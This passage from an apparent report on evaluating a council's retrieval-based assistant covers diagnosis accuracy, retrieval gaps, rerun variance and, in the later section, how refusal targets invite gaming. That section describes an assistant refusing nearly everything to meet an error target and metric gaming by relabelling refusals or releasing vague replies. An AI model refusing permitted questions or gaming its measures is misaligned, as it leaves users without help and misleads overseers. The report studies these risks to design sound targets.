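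To check the diagnoses, experts labelled 150 replies. The software agreed with them on 108 before the improvements and 123 afterwards. On the 52 replies that the team had set aside while making changes, agreement rose from 35 to 40, a small gain that may be partly due to chance. About two-thirds of the 150 replies had a label from only one expert. An operator using the software would still send more than one case in six to the wrong team, which is tolerable for planning repairs but not for acting on a single case without a person checking it.

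Repeated questions distorted the counts. One opening question appeared 33 times, and the five largest groups of failing questions, on subjects such as logging in and submitting jobs, accounted for 106 conversations. Grouping the failures produced a list of repairs in order of demand. A council could do the same with refusals, counting the people affected to set priorities and the distinct questions to see how widespread the problem is.

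In a separate set of questions with reference answers, 76% of the facts missing from the retrieved passages were elsewhere in the collection, so at most 24% were absent from it altogether. If a council's website is similar, most of its refusals for lack of evidence call for better search, and writing more pages would do little to reduce them.

In one experiment, rerunning an unchanged system altered 27 of 188 individual results, although the overall rate moved by less than two percentage points. In other experiments, about a quarter of the individual responses changed. An operator should therefore run its test questions twice on the old version before comparing it with a new one. If 8% of outcomes change without an update, a *D* of 10% after an update is only weak evidence that the update had an effect.

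No documentation repair has yet reached the live assistant, because page owners must approve the new pages that the software drafts, and no draft has completed that process. In an offline trial, the team gave the model a new page about AI coding tools, a subject missing from the collection. The share of expected facts in its answers rose from 7% to 20%, while an unrelated page of the same length had no such effect. The trial covered only four questions and bypassed the search, so it shows that the page was useful but not that the live assistant would find it.

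### The danger of refusal targets

The objection to setting a target for reducing refusals is that the easiest way to meet it is to lower the threshold. If the council's manager asked for a refusal rate below 15%, the engineers could release the "low" band of drafts as well. The rate would immediately fall from 26% to 14%, but unsupported answers would rise from 20 to 80 per 1,000 questions. Staff could also meet the target by relabelling refusals as out-of-scope questions or by letting through vague replies that answer nothing.

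Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants described this problem as Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop being informative once people are under pressure to improve it. Jiang and colleagues saw a mild version when they changed a prompt to stop their assistant asking unnecessary clarifying questions. They noticed it because they had measured both unnecessary questions and failures to ask necessary ones. On 288 test questions, one model's clarifying questions fell from 128 to 101, but its failures to ask a necessary one rose from 4 to 9. Another model's clarifying questions fell from 68 to 37, while its failures rose from 17 to 24.

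The usual reply is to read the refusal rate alongside an error rate from human review, which would probably work here. Among 100 released answers, reviewers would expect about three unsupported ones before the threshold changed and about nine after, so they would usually notice the change within a week or two. Smaller changes could go unnoticed for months. This check also depends on honest reviews, so someone outside the team that has to meet the target should choose the sample, and the chart should show every change to the threshold.

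An assistant could meet a target for wrong answers alone by refusing nearly everything. Abbas and colleagues point out that a refusal is little burden to the operator but leaves the user with the work still to do. Counting the cases that staff have closed isn't a reliable way to check whether that work gets done. At one supercomputing centre, 18% of the support requests marked as complete had not been resolved.

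A better target is to reduce needless refusals while keeping unsupported answers below a fixed limit. The council might aim to cut needless refusals from 80 to 40 per 1,000 questions, with no more than 3% of released answers unsupported. Meeting both conditions would lower the refusal rate from 26% to about 22%. Releasing answers in the "low" band would exceed the 3% limit, so the engineers would have to improve the grader instead.
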